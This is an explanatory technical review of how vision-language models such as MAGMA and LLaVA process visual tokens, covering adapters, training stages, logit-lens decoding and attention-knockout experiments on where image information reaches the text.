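In the last two rows, the connector no longer has to suit an unchanged language model, so it might learn to produce different visual tokens. The language model's layers might also process the same tokens differently. Benchmark scores can't separate these two effects.

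### How MAGMA's adapters work

Eichenberg and colleagues define an adapter as

A(h) = h + λ · W_up · ReLU(W_down · h)

The matrix W_down compresses the vector h to fewer numbers, ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, and W_up expands the result back to h's original length. The researchers either fixed the scaling factor λ at 1 or trained it.

If B is the attention or the MLP of a layer, the adapted layer replaces B(h) with one of these:

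- parallel: B(h) + A(h)
- sequential: B(h) + A(B(h))

A parallel adapter receives the same input as B, while a sequential one receives B's output. Read literally, both formulas also add a second copy of the adapter's input, because A's output already includes it. The adapter's trainable part is the correction, λ · W_up · ReLU(W_down · x), where x is the adapter's input.

The *downsample factor* says how strongly W_down compresses. GPT-J's vectors have 4,096 numbers, so a factor of 4 leaves 1,024:

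2 × 4,096 × 1,024 ≈ 8.4 million weights per adapter

28 × 8.4 million ≈ 235 million weights with one adapter in each layer

MAGMA's adapters have about 4% as many weights as GPT-J, and 18 times as many as LiMBeR's matrix for the same encoder. Each adapter can still only change a state by adding a combination of the 1,024 columns of W_up.

Each adapter applies the same weights at every position, including the question and answer positions. It could therefore improve MAGMA's results by making the visual tokens easier for GPT-J to process, or by changing the text positions so that they extract more information from the same visual tokens. It could also just make GPT-J's output read more like a caption.

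Because MAGMA's training does not change GPT-J's original weights, removing the adapters restores GPT-J exactly. But the connector was trained with the adapters in place, so the visual tokens may work less well without them.

### Adapters compared with a prefix alone

Eichenberg and colleagues trained seven versions of MAGMA on about 3.8 million image-text pairs each. They also trained the CLIP encoder in all seven, so even the version without adapters has more trained weights than LiMBeR. The table's average covers four sets of questions about images, each tested with zero, one, two and four examples in the prompt. The NoCaps scores are CIDEr scores.

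| Form | Attention factor | MLP factor | VQAv2, none | VQAv2, four | Average | NoCaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adapters | – | – | 36.4% | 41.8% | 20.4% | 45.7 |
| Sequential | – | 4 | 32.7% | 43.8% | 20.4% | 45.8 |
| Sequential | – | 2 | 34.7% | 43.2% | 20.4% | 43.2 |
| Parallel | – | 4 | 36.5% | 43.8% | 21.3% | 36.0 |
| Sequential | 8 | 8 | 36.6% | 45.2% | 22.6% | 42.2 |
| Sequential | 12 | 6 | 36.9% | 44.7% | 22.5% | 56.2 |
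| Parallel, λ trained | 8 | 8 | 34.9% | 45.4% | 21.4% | 47.1 |

(For the second row, Eichenberg and colleagues print an average of 20.0% in one place and 20.4% in another. The sixteen scores average 20.4%.)

Sequential adapters on the MLPs alone did not raise the average score, even with twice as many weights. Splitting the original number of weights between adapters on the attention layers and the MLPs raised it by about two points. Eichenberg and colleagues conclude that adapting the attention layers is key. The results for parallel adapters support this less clearly, because attention adapters made almost no difference to their average score.

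The adapters helped mostly when the prompt contained examples. On VQAv2, the version with a factor of 8 in both places scored 0.2 points higher than the one without adapters when given no examples, and 3.4 points higher when given four. Merullo and colleagues also found that MAGMA did better than LiMBeR with CLIP only when the prompt contained four examples. Training used single image-caption pairs, so this benefit did not come from training on prompts with several images.

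Eichenberg and colleagues also suggest that more adapter weights on the MLPs help with tasks that need outside knowledge. They point to the version with factors of 12 and 6, which did best on NoCaps and very well on OKVQA. But the version with a factor of 2 has three times as many MLP adapter weights and did worse on both. The paper reports only one training run for each version, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

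The 32.7% and 43.8% shown beside LiMBeR's results come from the second row. That version, like the other six, trained on a dataset called CC12M. The final models trained on the mixture of 25 million pairs, which includes VQAv2's training questions. The training data mattered far more than the adapters. One final model had the same adapters as the fifth row and trained for the same number of steps, but it scored 60.0% on VQAv2 without examples, compared with 36.6% for the fifth row.

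Captioning scores also depend heavily on the prompt. Adding the words "A picture of" raised the COCO score of the longest-trained MAGMA from 7.5 to 57.1. Those words come after the image, so the causal mask kept the visual tokens' states the same with or without them. A low caption score may therefore be a poor measure of what the visual tokens contain.

No published study appears to have decoded MAGMA's visual tokens or compared its internal states with those of an unadapted GPT-J, so it is unknown whether the adapters make visual tokens more text-like.

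### LLaVA's two training stages

In LLaVA's first stage, Liu and colleagues trained only the connector. In the second, they kept CLIP frozen and trained the connector together with Vicuna, which has about 30 times as many weights as the adapters in the calculation above. They lowered the learning rate from 0.002 in the first stage to 0.00002 in the second, so each step of the second stage changes the weights much less.

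LLaVA's second stage used 158,000 examples that Liu and colleagues generated with GPT-4. GPT-4 received only text (captions of each image and the coordinates of its objects) and produced conversations, detailed descriptions and questions that require reasoning. These examples train Vicuna on the kind of exchange it will later have with users. The fine-tuning experiments with Frozen and with Koh and colleagues' system instead trained the language model on captions, which damaged other abilities.

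LLaVA-1.5 uses the same two training stages, with 558,000 image-caption pairs in the first and 665,000 examples in the second. The second set includes questions from academic benchmarks and text conversations from the ShareGPT collection.

Liu and colleagues argue that freezing the language model makes the form of an answer harder to control. Their example is InstructBLIP, which trains only its connector on instructions. When a user asked whether an image was unusual and requested a detailed explanation, the model answered "yes". They argue that the visual tokens in such a model have to set the length of the answer, as in prefix tuning, and that the connector may be too small to do this well.

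Another example in the same paper weakens the argument. After only the first stage, with Vicuna still unchanged, LLaVA described the colour of a man's shirt in a full sentence. When prompted for a single word or phrase, it answered "Yellow." A frozen language model can evidently follow at least some formatting instructions in the text.

### Whether training makes visual tokens more readable

ClipCap gave the first hint that training the language model changes the visual tokens themselves. Its prefix was readable only in the version that trained GPT-2, but that version also used a different connector. Mokady and colleagues also tried the other two combinations on COCO captions, without publishing the nearest words for them:

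| Connector | GPT-2 frozen | GPT-2 trained |
|---|---|---|
| MLP | 92.4 | 108.4 (readable) |
| Transformer | 113.1 (unreadable) | 109.8 |

The choice of connector changed the CIDEr score by 20.7 points with GPT-2 frozen and by only 1.4 with GPT-2 trained. A trained language model can apparently make up for a simple connector. This fits Mokady and colleagues' explanation that the connector for a frozen GPT-2 must also steer it towards captions. Someone would have to decode the prefixes from the other two versions to find out whether freezing or the connector made the prefix unreadable.

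Training GPT-2 can also move its word embeddings, which the embedding lens compares with the visual tokens. The prefix could therefore be readable because training changed the visual tokens or the word embeddings.

Krojer and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison with the language model OLMo-7B and a CLIP encoder. They kept the connector's design the same and varied only whether training also changed OLMo's weights. Their method, LatentLens, finds the contextual text vectors closest to each visual token. They then use GPT-5 to judge whether any of the five nearest words relate to the image.

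By this measure, 72.3% of visual tokens were interpretable with OLMo frozen and 77.8% with OLMo trained, averaged over layers. This 5.5-point gain is much smaller than ClipCap's contrast between readable and unreadable prefixes would suggest. Part of the gain could be chance because the evaluation used only 100 image patches, though retraining the frozen version from a different random starting point changed the result by only 0.4 points.

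Training OLMo changed which words were nearest. On average, 1.9 of the five nearest words matched those of the original frozen version, compared with 2.5 when only the starting point changed.

The training task had a much larger effect than freezing. When Krojer and colleagues trained the system only to answer "top" or "bottom" to questions about an object's position, the interpretable share fell to 38.1% with OLMo frozen and 42.1% with OLMo trained. The words that still counted were generic, such as "upper" and "background". The researchers conclude that interpretable visual tokens require a language-based task such as captioning. But a task with two possible answers also provides little training signal for conveying anything except position, so a richer task without captions might have worked as well.

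### How training changes similarity and movement through the layers

Shukor and Cord also compared LLaVA-1.5 with LLaVA-1.5-2, their variant that keeps Vicuna frozen throughout. The average similarity between visual and text tokens was higher when Vicuna was trained. But in both models, visual and text tokens stayed in separate narrow cones, and the overlap between the weights that mattered for images and for text was about the same. Shukor and Cord conclude that training the language model does not substantially alter how the tokens behave.

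Like the rise through the layers, the higher similarity doesn't show which kind of token changed. The comparison may also disadvantage the frozen variant, which was trained with settings that Liu and colleagues chose for a model whose language part was trained too.

Krojer and colleagues found a different pattern in Qwen2-VL, which had much more visual training. Its developers trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens in several stages and unfroze the language model in some of them. The cosine similarity between each visual token and its own state at the input fell from 0.96 in the early layers to 0.10 in the late ones. In the researchers' own systems with frozen language models, it often stayed above 0.8 through the middle layers.

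The amount of training could explain why LLaVA's visual tokens kept their usual behaviour while Qwen2-VL's did not. But Qwen2-VL's vision encoder was also trained, its images are prepared differently, and Krojer and colleagues did not compare it with a frozen version trained on the same data. A difference in vector length is another possible cause.

### Which layers the second stage needs to train

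Palacios, Basile and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction*, compared models before and after visual instruction tuning, the kind of training in LLaVA's second stage. They took questions about images and made a second version of each prompt, with a caption in place of the image. Then they compared the states of the two versions at the last position of the prompt, using a measure called *information imbalance*:

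Δ(image → text) = (2/N²) · Σᵢ rᵢ

For each of the N prompts, the researchers find the other prompt whose image version is closest to its own. The rank r measures how close the text versions of the same two prompts are. It is 1 if they are also nearest neighbours, 2 if one other prompt is closer, and so on. With 3,000 prompts and an average rank of 150, Δ would be 0.1. If the two arrangements were unrelated, Δ would be about 1.

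Tuning made the image and text versions much better at predicting each other's neighbours, mainly in the middle layers (layers 6 to 13 of 32 in LLaVA-1.5-7B). In the later layers, the text versions still predicted the image versions better than the reverse, most clearly in LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B.

This result concerns the last text position, so it doesn't show that the visual tokens became more text-like. Better answers could also explain it. Both versions of a prompt contain the same question, and a tuned model more often reaches the same answer from the image as from the caption, which would bring the two states closer together.

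Palacios and colleagues then repeated the tuning but trained only layers 6 to 16 in LLaVA and layers 8 to 25 of 36 in OneVision. For comparison, they trained all the remaining layers instead. In every case they also trained the connector and, for OneVision, the vision encoder. Scores are percentages of the fully trained model's score.

| Test | LLaVA, middle layers | LLaVA, other layers | OneVision, middle layers | OneVision, other layers |
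|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 98.2 | 92.5 | 101.2 | 98.5 |
| Open questions | 100.2 | 95.0 | 99.1 | 95.0 |
| Captioning | 98.5 | 97.1 | 98.3 | 99.0 |
| Captioning | 98.5 | 97.1 | 98.3 | 99.0 |
| All 20 benchmarks | 98.9 | 93.7 | 100.4 | 98.0 |

In LLaVA, training 11 middle layers worked better than training the other 21, so which layers were trained mattered more than how many. Training only the middle layers also cut tuning time by 14%. For LLaVA-like models, a second stage that freezes two thirds of the layers is therefore nearly as good as one that trains them all.

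The percentages are relative to the fully trained model, not a frozen one, so they do not show how much training the middle layers adds to training the connector alone. Training the other layers still reached 93.7%, so much of LLaVA's performance does not depend on changing the middle layers.

Palacios and colleagues argue that the middle layers matter most for tasks that depend on the image. They measured this dependence as the share of a benchmark's score that models lose without the image. The advantage of training the middle layers rose with this share (rank correlation of about 0.5). They left captioning out of the calculation because it is impossible without the image. Although captioning depends on the image most, training the middle layers had only a small advantage for it in LLaVA and a slight disadvantage in OneVision. The explanation may therefore hold for answering questions but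 not for describing images.

### Effects on text-only ability

Changing a language model's weights can make it worse at tasks without images. *Locate-then-Merge* (2025) measured Llama3 and Mistral before and after visual instruction tuning. Accuracy fell on most text datasets, especially GSM8K (math word problems) and ARC-Challenge (science questions). The exception was Mistral on CommonsenseQA. *Zero-Shot Vision Encoder Grafting via LLM Surrogates* (2025) found a significant drop on most text benchmarks even in a language model with 70 billion weights.

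The usual remedy for lost language performance is to mix text-only examples into the training data. *LinguDistill* (2026) instead uses the original language model as a teacher. During training, the teacher has access to the tuned model's keys and values, including those computed from images, and the tuned model learns from the teacher's predictions on language-heavy data. This recovered the lost performance while keeping results on visual tasks close to those of standard training. The final model is no larger because it doesn't include the teacher.

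A simpler idea is to restore the original weights, much as one can remove MAGMA's adapters. *Locate-then-Merge* reports that doing this with Llama3 and Mistral sharply reduced accuracy on visual tasks. This may be because the visual tokens had come to depend on the changed weights, or because the original models had not learned to answer in the way that scores well on the benchmarks. MAGMA's adapters are separate from GPT-J's weights, so any loss of text ability is not permanent. But GPT-J's original text ability is guaranteed only while the adapters are switched off, because they also change how the model processes every word it reads or writes.

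## Which words LLaVA's visual tokens decode to at each layer

LLaVA's second training stage changes Vicuna's weights, but it sets no target word for any visual token. Neo and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025, examined what the visual tokens of LLaVA-1.5 contain after this training. In one experiment, they replaced tokens to find out which part of the prefix holds the information about an object. In another, they applied the logit lens at every layer to find out whether the tokens turn into words. (They also used attention knockout to trace how the information reaches the answer.)

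### Replacing an object's tokens

CLIP's encoder mixes information across patches, so information about an object could end up in any of the 576 visual tokens. To locate it, Neo and colleagues selected COCO photographs with fewer than four labelled objects, including a small one that appeared only once. They covered this object with noise and kept the image only if the model recognised the object in the original but not in the covered version. This excluded images where the model could guess the object from the rest of the scene, such as a keyboard in front of a monitor. The final set had 4,318 images.

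The researchers then replaced chosen visual tokens with the average visual token from 50,000 ImageNet photographs. They used an average to keep the replacement similar to a normal visual token, although averaging vectors that point in different directions produces a shorter vector. They asked the model to describe the image and, separately, asked whether the object was in it. For 100 hand-picked images, they asked an open question such as "What is on the truck?" The table shows the share of previously correct responses that became incorrect after the replacement.

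| Tokens replaced | Average number | Descriptions | Yes/no answers | Open answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 12.6 | 33.3% | 15.4% | 33.3% |
| Object and adjacent tokens | 33.4 | 71.8% | 51.3% | 86.7% |
| Object and tokens up to two positions away | 60 | 76.9% | 64.1% | 92.2% |
| Unusually long vectors | 3.1 | 5.1% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Random | 100 | 7.3% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Random | 250 | 24.4% | 0.0% | 16.7% |

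(The caption in the paper describes lower percentages as a greater impact. But the column headings call the figures decreases, and the abstract reports a drop of over 70%, so higher figures mean more damage.)

Replacing the object's own tokens, about 2% of the prefix, made a third of the descriptions fail. Replacing the adjacent tokens as well, an average of 33.4 tokens in total, more than doubled the failure rate. Replacing 40 random tokens caused fewer failures than this, and so did replacing the 40 tokens that mattered most for the answer "Yes" according to integrated gradients. This method adds up gradients as the input changes step by step from a neutral one to the real one.

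The gradient method may have done worse because the tokens around an object duplicate each other's information, so removing some leaves enough in the rest. The results for random tokens support this explanation. Replacing 250 of them removes 43% of the prefix and, on average, 43% of the object's region, yet three quarters of the descriptions still named the object.

Some information probably also spread beyond the region. The model could not recognise the object when noise covered its pixels, but it still answered 36% of the yes/no questions correctly after the researchers replaced all tokens up to two positions away.

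The random tokens are scattered across the image, while the object's tokens form a single block. Replacing a block of the same size elsewhere would be a better control, because it would show how much damage comes from replacing a block that doesn't contain the object.

The LLaVA-1.5 percentages also seem to come from far fewer than 4,318 images. When the researchers replaced tokens on or around the object, all the figures for descriptions and yes/no answers were multiples of 1/39 (28/39 is 71.79%), and those for open answers were multiples of 1/90. With 39 images, the 95% confidence interval for the 71.8% runs from about 56% to 83%. The effect is large enough to be clear even with so few images, and LLaVA-Phi, a similar system with a smaller language model, showed the same pattern. Replacing the object's tokens and the adjacent ones in LLaVA-Phi made 82.9% of descriptions, 86.5% of yes/no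 answers and 96.2% of open answers fail.

### Register tokens

Earlier research found that vision transformers, including a version of CLIP, turn a few background patches into *register tokens*, which have unusually long vectors and seem to hold information about the whole image. To test whether the language model relies mainly on these, Neo and colleagues replaced the tokens whose vector length differed from the mean by more than two standard deviations, and very little changed.

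LLaVA can evidently recognise a small object without register tokens, but the test made any contribution from those tokens hard to detect. The filter had removed the images in which the rest of the scene revealed what the object was, which are the ones where information about the whole scene would help most. The object's own tokens also stayed in place, so the model could use them even if the register tokens held the same information.

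*Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) also found that these tokens made little difference. It identified an average of 3.3 such patches per image in the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. Leaving them out of an analysis of which patches supply information to the question did not change the results on six question-answering tasks.

Studies disagree about how much attention language models give to register tokens. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (2025) found that, in LLaVA-7B and three other models, tokens with longer vectors in the vision encoder received more attention from the language model while it generated text. But *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* reports that the language model gives little attention to the tokens with the longest encoder vectors and attends mostly to other visual tokens. Attention is an indirect measure of a token's contribution, because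 a token can receive a lot of it and still have little effect on the answer. Replacing the tokens tests their contribution directly.

### Words, fragments and stray numbers

In the second experiment, Neo and colleagues applied the logit lens to every visual token after each layer and took the highest-scoring vocabulary entry. In the late layers, these entries often described the token's image patch, sometimes in more detail than the object's name would. For a photograph of a woman in a patterned sweater, the entries included "swe", "pattern", "diam" and "cross". For a child's face, they included "look" and "gaz".

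Fragments appear because the vocabulary contains pieces of words as well as whole ones. A language model writes "sweater" by producing "swe" first, and the logit lens returns only one piece. The researchers guessed how the fragments ended, reading "diam" as "diamond" although it could also begin "diameter". Their guesses may therefore account for some of the apparent match with the image.

Some of the decoded words were in languages other than English. For example, patches in a photograph of a switch decoded to the Chinese and Korean for "year" and "month". This surprised the researchers because earlier work had found that in Llama models, text in other languages tends to decode to English words in the middle layers. One possible explanation is that a word and its translation have similar output vectors, so a small difference can decide which ranks first.

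In a photograph of apples, patches in the background decoded to numbers that seemed to count the apples. When the researchers replaced the visual tokens at those positions, the model's description hardly changed, and some of the numbers still appeared. The replacement had removed the encoder's information from those tokens, so the remaining numbers must have arisen inside Vicuna, perhaps through attention to earlier visual tokens. A decoded word therefore doesn't always describe the patch at its position.

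### What a match rate of 23.7% means

Neo and colleagues also counted exact matches in 170 COCO images. For each image, they found the layer where the largest share of the object's positions decoded to its class name. That share averaged 23.7%, and the layer averaged 25.7 out of 33, counting the input and Vicuna's 32 layers.

The result was much weaker for Qwen2-VL-2B, at 6.5% in layer 25.1 of 29 on average. Unlike LLaVA, Qwen2-VL-2B had some matches in the early layers. The two models differ in size, vision encoder and training, so the comparison doesn't show which difference matters.

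Vicuna's vocabulary has 32,000 entries, so 23.7% is far above chance. But this figure uses the best layer for each image, and any fixed layer would score lower. The count also covers only positions on the object, so it doesn't measure how often the same word appears elsewhere in the picture.

In other ways the criterion is too strict. "Brown" on a dog's fur, "puppy" and the Chinese word for "dog" all count as misses. The other 76.3% of positions therefore include good descriptions as well as nonsense, and we can't tell from that percentage how many there are of each.

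Several studies used looser criteria. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) measured the probability that the logit lens gives to a patch's correct label, even if another word ranks first. In LLaVA, random labels had probabilities near zero, and correct labels had much higher ones. *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations* (2024) took an object's highest probability across all patches and layers. This maximum helped distinguish objects in the image from absent ones, and the patches that gave an object a high probability tended to be where the object was.

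*Phase Diagram of Vision Large Language Models Inference* (2024) instead measured the share of words from human captions that appeared among the decoded words. This share rose from 0.1 to 0.39 between layers 10 and 32, then fell. The paper suggests that the later layers prepare the output instead of encoding the image.

These studies broadly agree that readable words appear late. *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) places them in layers 19 to 26 of LLaVA-1.5-7B. In an example from Veikherman and colleagues, image patches of a plate were uninformative in the early layers and decoded to "plate", "white" and "round" only from the middle layers onwards. But all the studies used the logit lens, so errors in that method could affect them all.

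### Why the logit lens can misread a patch

The logit lens predicts the next word, so it can miss what a patch shows. In an image containing printed text, Krojer and colleagues found that the logit lens returned "potato" at a visual token covering the word "couch". They also found fragments, punctuation and unrelated Chinese words, and the tuned lens did not make more tokens interpretable.

Training does not directly optimize visual tokens to decode to the correct words. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026) show in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* that the usual next-word loss sends no training signal to the last layer's visual states. Visual states in earlier layers receive a signal only through attention from later positions.

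Neo and colleagues were surprised that the logit lens worked at all, because the model isn't trained to predict the next word at visual positions. They suggest that transformers build up predictions by promoting words in the vocabulary, and that this also happens at visual positions. The weights are the same at every position, so layers that learned to do this for text will apply the same operations to visual tokens.

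Such readings can be unreliable in vision transformers. In *The Explainability Illusion*, Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026) took the final step of several image models, which normally reads a single summary token, and applied it to each patch. The correct class scored higher on the object than on the background in 98.4% of images for ViT-B/16, a standard classifier, but in only 4.3% for CLIP-L/14, the type of encoder that LLaVA uses. They also proved that a small transformer can solve the same task perfectly with either pattern, so a model can work well even if decoding its patches gives a misleading map.

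The late appearance of words may also be partly due to the lens. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, trained a connector of 50 million weights for GLM-5.2, a frozen language model with 743 billion weights and 78 layers. On photographs of a dog on grass, the logit lens preferred "grass" to "dog" on the dog's patches until the middle layers. They compared this with a *Jacobian lens*, which replaces each word's output vector u_w with

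v_w = average of ∂(u_w · h_final)/∂h

where h is the state at the chosen layer and h_final the state after the last one. This direction shows how a small change in h would affect the word's final score, so it takes the remaining layers into account approximately. With this lens, the dog's patches read as "dog" from layer 12.

In a control comparing "dog" with "cat", the Jacobian lens distinguished the animals from the first layer. The logit lens was unreliable until about layer 50. Until about layer 45, it often ranked "dog" above "cat" even on patches that showed a cat, evidently reflecting GLM's general bias toward "dog".

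Lee and colleagues then tested whether the model uses the Jacobian directions. Adding the direction for "cat" to the visual positions covering a dog raised the score for "cat" above the score for "dog" in at least 22 of 24 cases. Adding the output vector for "cat", which the logit lens uses, did so in at most one.

This is good evidence that the logit lens misses early content in GLM-5.2, but it may not apply to LLaVA. In three smaller Qwen3 models, the Jacobian lens recovered little from the early layers, and the logit lens worked better in the late ones. Choosing between two given words is also much easier than ranking the right one first among 32,000. Using another method, *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (2026) also reports that visual tokens align with language in early layers.

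Even a correct reading doesn't show that the model uses the word, because later layers may overwrite it, as *PatchLens* (2026) notes.

### Removing a shared text direction

In *When Language Overwrites Vision*, Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that many patches decoded to commas, articles and prepositions in layers 26 to 28. They attribute this to "over-alignment", in which training pushes visual tokens so strongly towards text that general features of language hide the details of the image.

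To remove these features, they collected vectors for the tokens of many captions and used principal component analysis to find the directions k₁, k₂ and so on in which the vectors vary most. The top directions were nearly the same for different sets of captions. They then changed each visual vector v to

v′ = v − Σᵢ ((v − m) · kᵢ) kᵢ

where m is the average text vector. This gives every visual token the same value along the chosen directions, so differences along them can no longer affect the reading.

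Suppose m is zero, a patch has the state (3, 1), and the shared text direction is (1, 0). If the output vectors are (1, 0) for a comma and (0, 2) for "bench", the comma scores 3 and "bench" scores 2, so the patch decodes to a comma. The correction changes the state to (0, 1), which lowers the comma's score to 0 and leaves "bench" at 2, so the patch decodes to "bench".

Saini and colleagues' examples show the same kind of change. Patches that had decoded to "a", "in" and "by" now decode to "doorway", "man" and "refrigerator". But the examples cover only 11 patches, and the researchers don't count how often the new words fit the image.

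A simpler possible explanation than over-alignment is that the lens is built to predict the next word, and commas and articles are very common next words. The lens could therefore return them even if the image content were intact, and the correction may just remove this preference for common words.

Saini and colleagues also found that a linear probe recognised objects better after the correction. Removing directions can't add information, so the correction must have made existing information easier for the probe to use. The share of LLaVA-1.5's captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 52.8% to 45.6% after the correction, but the share of real objects that it mentioned also fell, from 77.9% to 75.1%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from naming fewer objects. In Qwen2.5-VL, the share of captions with an absent object fell from 35.2% to 29.8% without a drop in the share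 of real objects mentioned, which is better evidence that the removed directions contributed to hallucination.

### Training patches to decode correctly

Esmaeilkhani and Latecki took the opposite approach and trained visual tokens to decode to the right word. They added a second loss to the usual one. For a word w, such as "cat", it is

L_lens = − mean over patches in the box of log p(w | h_L(s)) − mean over the other patches of log(1 − p(w | h_L(s)))

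where h_L(s) is the last layer's state at visual position s, p is the logit lens probability computed from it, and the box is a rectangle that people had drawn around the cat. The loss is small when "cat" has a high probability inside the box and a low one outside it. The researchers gave it half the weight of the usual loss and trained the connector and small additions to the language model's weights, leaving the output matrix unchanged.

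| Test | Model | Before training | Usual loss | Both losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining a described object (RefCOCO) | LLaVA-1.5 | 59.4 | 61.2 | 67.8 |
| Outlining a described object (RefCOCO) | Qwen2.5-VL | 63.2 | 65.1 | 71.2 |
| Whether an object is present (POPE) | LLaVA-1.5 | 86.2% | 90.0% | 92.4% |
| Whether an object is present (POPE) | Qwen2.5-VL | 86.8% | 90.5% | 93.9% |
| General questions (VQAv2) | LLaVA-1.5 | 78.8% | 78.9% | 79.0% |
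| General questions (VQAv2) | Qwen2.5-VL | 80.5% | 80.6% | 80.9% |

The first two rows give the percentage overlap between an object's real outline and the outline taken from the logit lens probabilities. LLaVA-1.5 already scored 59.4 before the extra training. This is compatible with Neo and colleagues' low rate of exact matches, because an outline only requires the probabilities to be higher on the object than elsewhere.

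The better outlines after training are unsurprising, because the new loss rewards almost the same thing. The training also makes the logit lens weaker evidence about how an ordinary model works, since the readings now reflect a target the researchers imposed.

The gains on POPE are more informative because the model had to answer in words. They can't come directly from the last layer's visual states, which no text position attends to. The new loss must have helped by changing the weights that produce earlier states or process the text. It also gave the model the objects' locations, which the usual loss did not use in the POPE training. A fairer comparison would give both versions the bounding boxes, for instance by training the version without the new loss to write out their coordinates.

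On VQAv2, the new loss added only 0.1 points for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.3 for Qwen2.5-VL. Both models could already answer most of these questions when their patches decoded poorly, so they do not seem to need correct words at the visual positions to answer correctly.

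## The layers at which image information reaches the text in LLaVA

The logit lens readings show what the visual positions contain, but not how that content reaches the final text position, where LLaVA produces its answer. Attention can carry it there by two routes. In the *direct route*, the final position attends to the visual tokens. In the *indirect route*, the words of the question attend to the visual tokens, and the final position then attends to those words. Researchers have mostly looked for these routes with attention knockout, and they disagree about which one LLaVA uses.

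### How attention knockout works

Attention knockout hides chosen earlier positions in the same way that the causal mask hides later ones:

1. Run the model normally and record its answer.
2. Choose the receiving positions i, such as the final text position, and the sending positions j, such as the visual tokens that cover a dog.
3. Set the mask entry Mᵢⱼ to −∞ for these pairs, in every attention head, over a window of consecutive layers.
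4. Run the model again and measure how much worse the answer gets.

Suppose the final position attends to just three earlier positions, and one head gives them the scores below. Softmax raises e to the power of each score, which gives 6, 1 and 3, and then divides each of these by their sum.

| Position | Score | Weight before | Weight after blocking the dog token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual token on the dog | 1.79 | 0.60 | 0 |
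| Visual token on the sofa | 0 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| The word "animal" in the question | 1.10 | 0.30 | 0.75 |

In this example, each position's value is a single number for how strongly it supports the answer "dog". If the dog token has a value of 1 and the others have 0, the knockout lowers the head's output from 0.60 to 0. But the word "animal" may have picked up information about the dog in an earlier layer. If "animal" has a value of 0.8, the output falls only from 0.84 to 0.60, because the head now gives "animal" more weight. A small drop can therefore mean that the blocked connection carried little information, or that the same information was available elsewhere.

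### Blocking an object's tokens from the final position

Neo and colleagues applied this method to LLaVA-1.5 using the 100 open questions from their replacement experiment, such as "What is on the truck?" They began the model's response with "It is a" and checked the next word. The table gives performance relative to the unmodified model, so 1.00 means the knockout had no effect.

| Sending tokens | Receiving tokens | Layers 1–10 | 5–14 | 11–20 | 15–24 | 21–31 | All |
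|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Final position | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Object and adjacent tokens | Final position | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Object and tokens up to two away | Final position | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| All except object and adjacent tokens | Final position | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Object and adjacent tokens | Last row of visual tokens | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
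| All except the last row | Last row of visual tokens | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Blocking the object and its neighbours hurt performance most in layers 15 to 24 and did not hurt it in layers 1 to 10. Neo and colleagues conclude that the model extracts information about the object directly from the object's tokens in the middle to late layers. They found the same pattern in LLaVA-Phi-3 with a sliding window of ten layers. With only 100 questions, the gap between 0.82 and 0.89 is six or seven answers, so the exact location of the peak is uncertain.

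The direct route can't be the only one, though. Replacing the object's tokens and their neighbours at the input made 86.7% of these open answers fail, but cutting the same tokens off from the final position in every layer lowered performance by only 33%. Much of the information must have travelled through other positions, either other visual tokens or the words of the question. Neo and colleagues did not block attention from the image to the question, so their experiment doesn't show which.

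The table also suggests some redundancy between layers. Blocking the object and its neighbours in three non-overlapping windows, layers 1–10, 11–20 and 21–31, caused drops of 0, 0.10 and 0.11. These add up to 0.21, but blocking them in all layers caused a drop of 0.33. When one window is blocked, information from the object can apparently still reach the final position through another.

Blocking the rest of the image mattered mainly in the first ten layers, where it left 0.88. Neo and colleagues suggest that the model takes in the context of the scene early. Alternatively, this knockout may disturb the model more generally. It hides over 500 tokens at once, and *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models* found that LLaVA-1.5-7B gives visual tokens a large share of its attention in the first layer when it names an object. Softmax has to move that attention to the few remaining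 positions, which could harm the answer even if the hidden tokens held nothing useful.

### A route through the words of the question

In *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang and colleagues blocked the indirect route too, and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They used about 5,500 questions in six categories from GQA, all of which the model answered correctly. Most of their published results are for the 13-billion-weight LLaVA-1.5, which has 40 layers. For each layer, they blocked a window of nine layers around it and measured the relative change in the probability of the right answer:

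change = 100 × (p_after − p_before) / p_before

Stopping the final position from attending to the image had almost no effect in five categories and a slight effect in the sixth, which asks where in the image an object is. Stopping that position from attending to the question lowered the probability by up to about 30%, mainly in the middle layers.

Stopping the question's words from attending to the image had the largest effects. Blocking this attention in the first layers (roughly 0 to 4) lowered the answer's probability by an average of 60%, and blocking it around layer 10 lowered it by about 21% in four of the categories. Most of the first drop came from patches outside the objects named in the question, and most of the second from patches on those objects. Zhang and colleagues infer that the question's words first absorb the scene as a whole and then the relevant objects. By the middle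 layers, the right answer had a probability of 20% to 70% at the final position, as measured with the logit lens.

The second stage is more convincing because it depends on a few relevant patches. The first drop could again be partly due to the disruption from hiding most of the prefix in the early layers, and it was much smaller in the 7-billion-parameter model.

Zhang and colleagues also deleted all visual tokens from the last 20 layers of the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.6. Accuracy on the six categories stayed the same and the model ran about 40% faster, which supports the claim that the final position doesn't need the image in the later layers.

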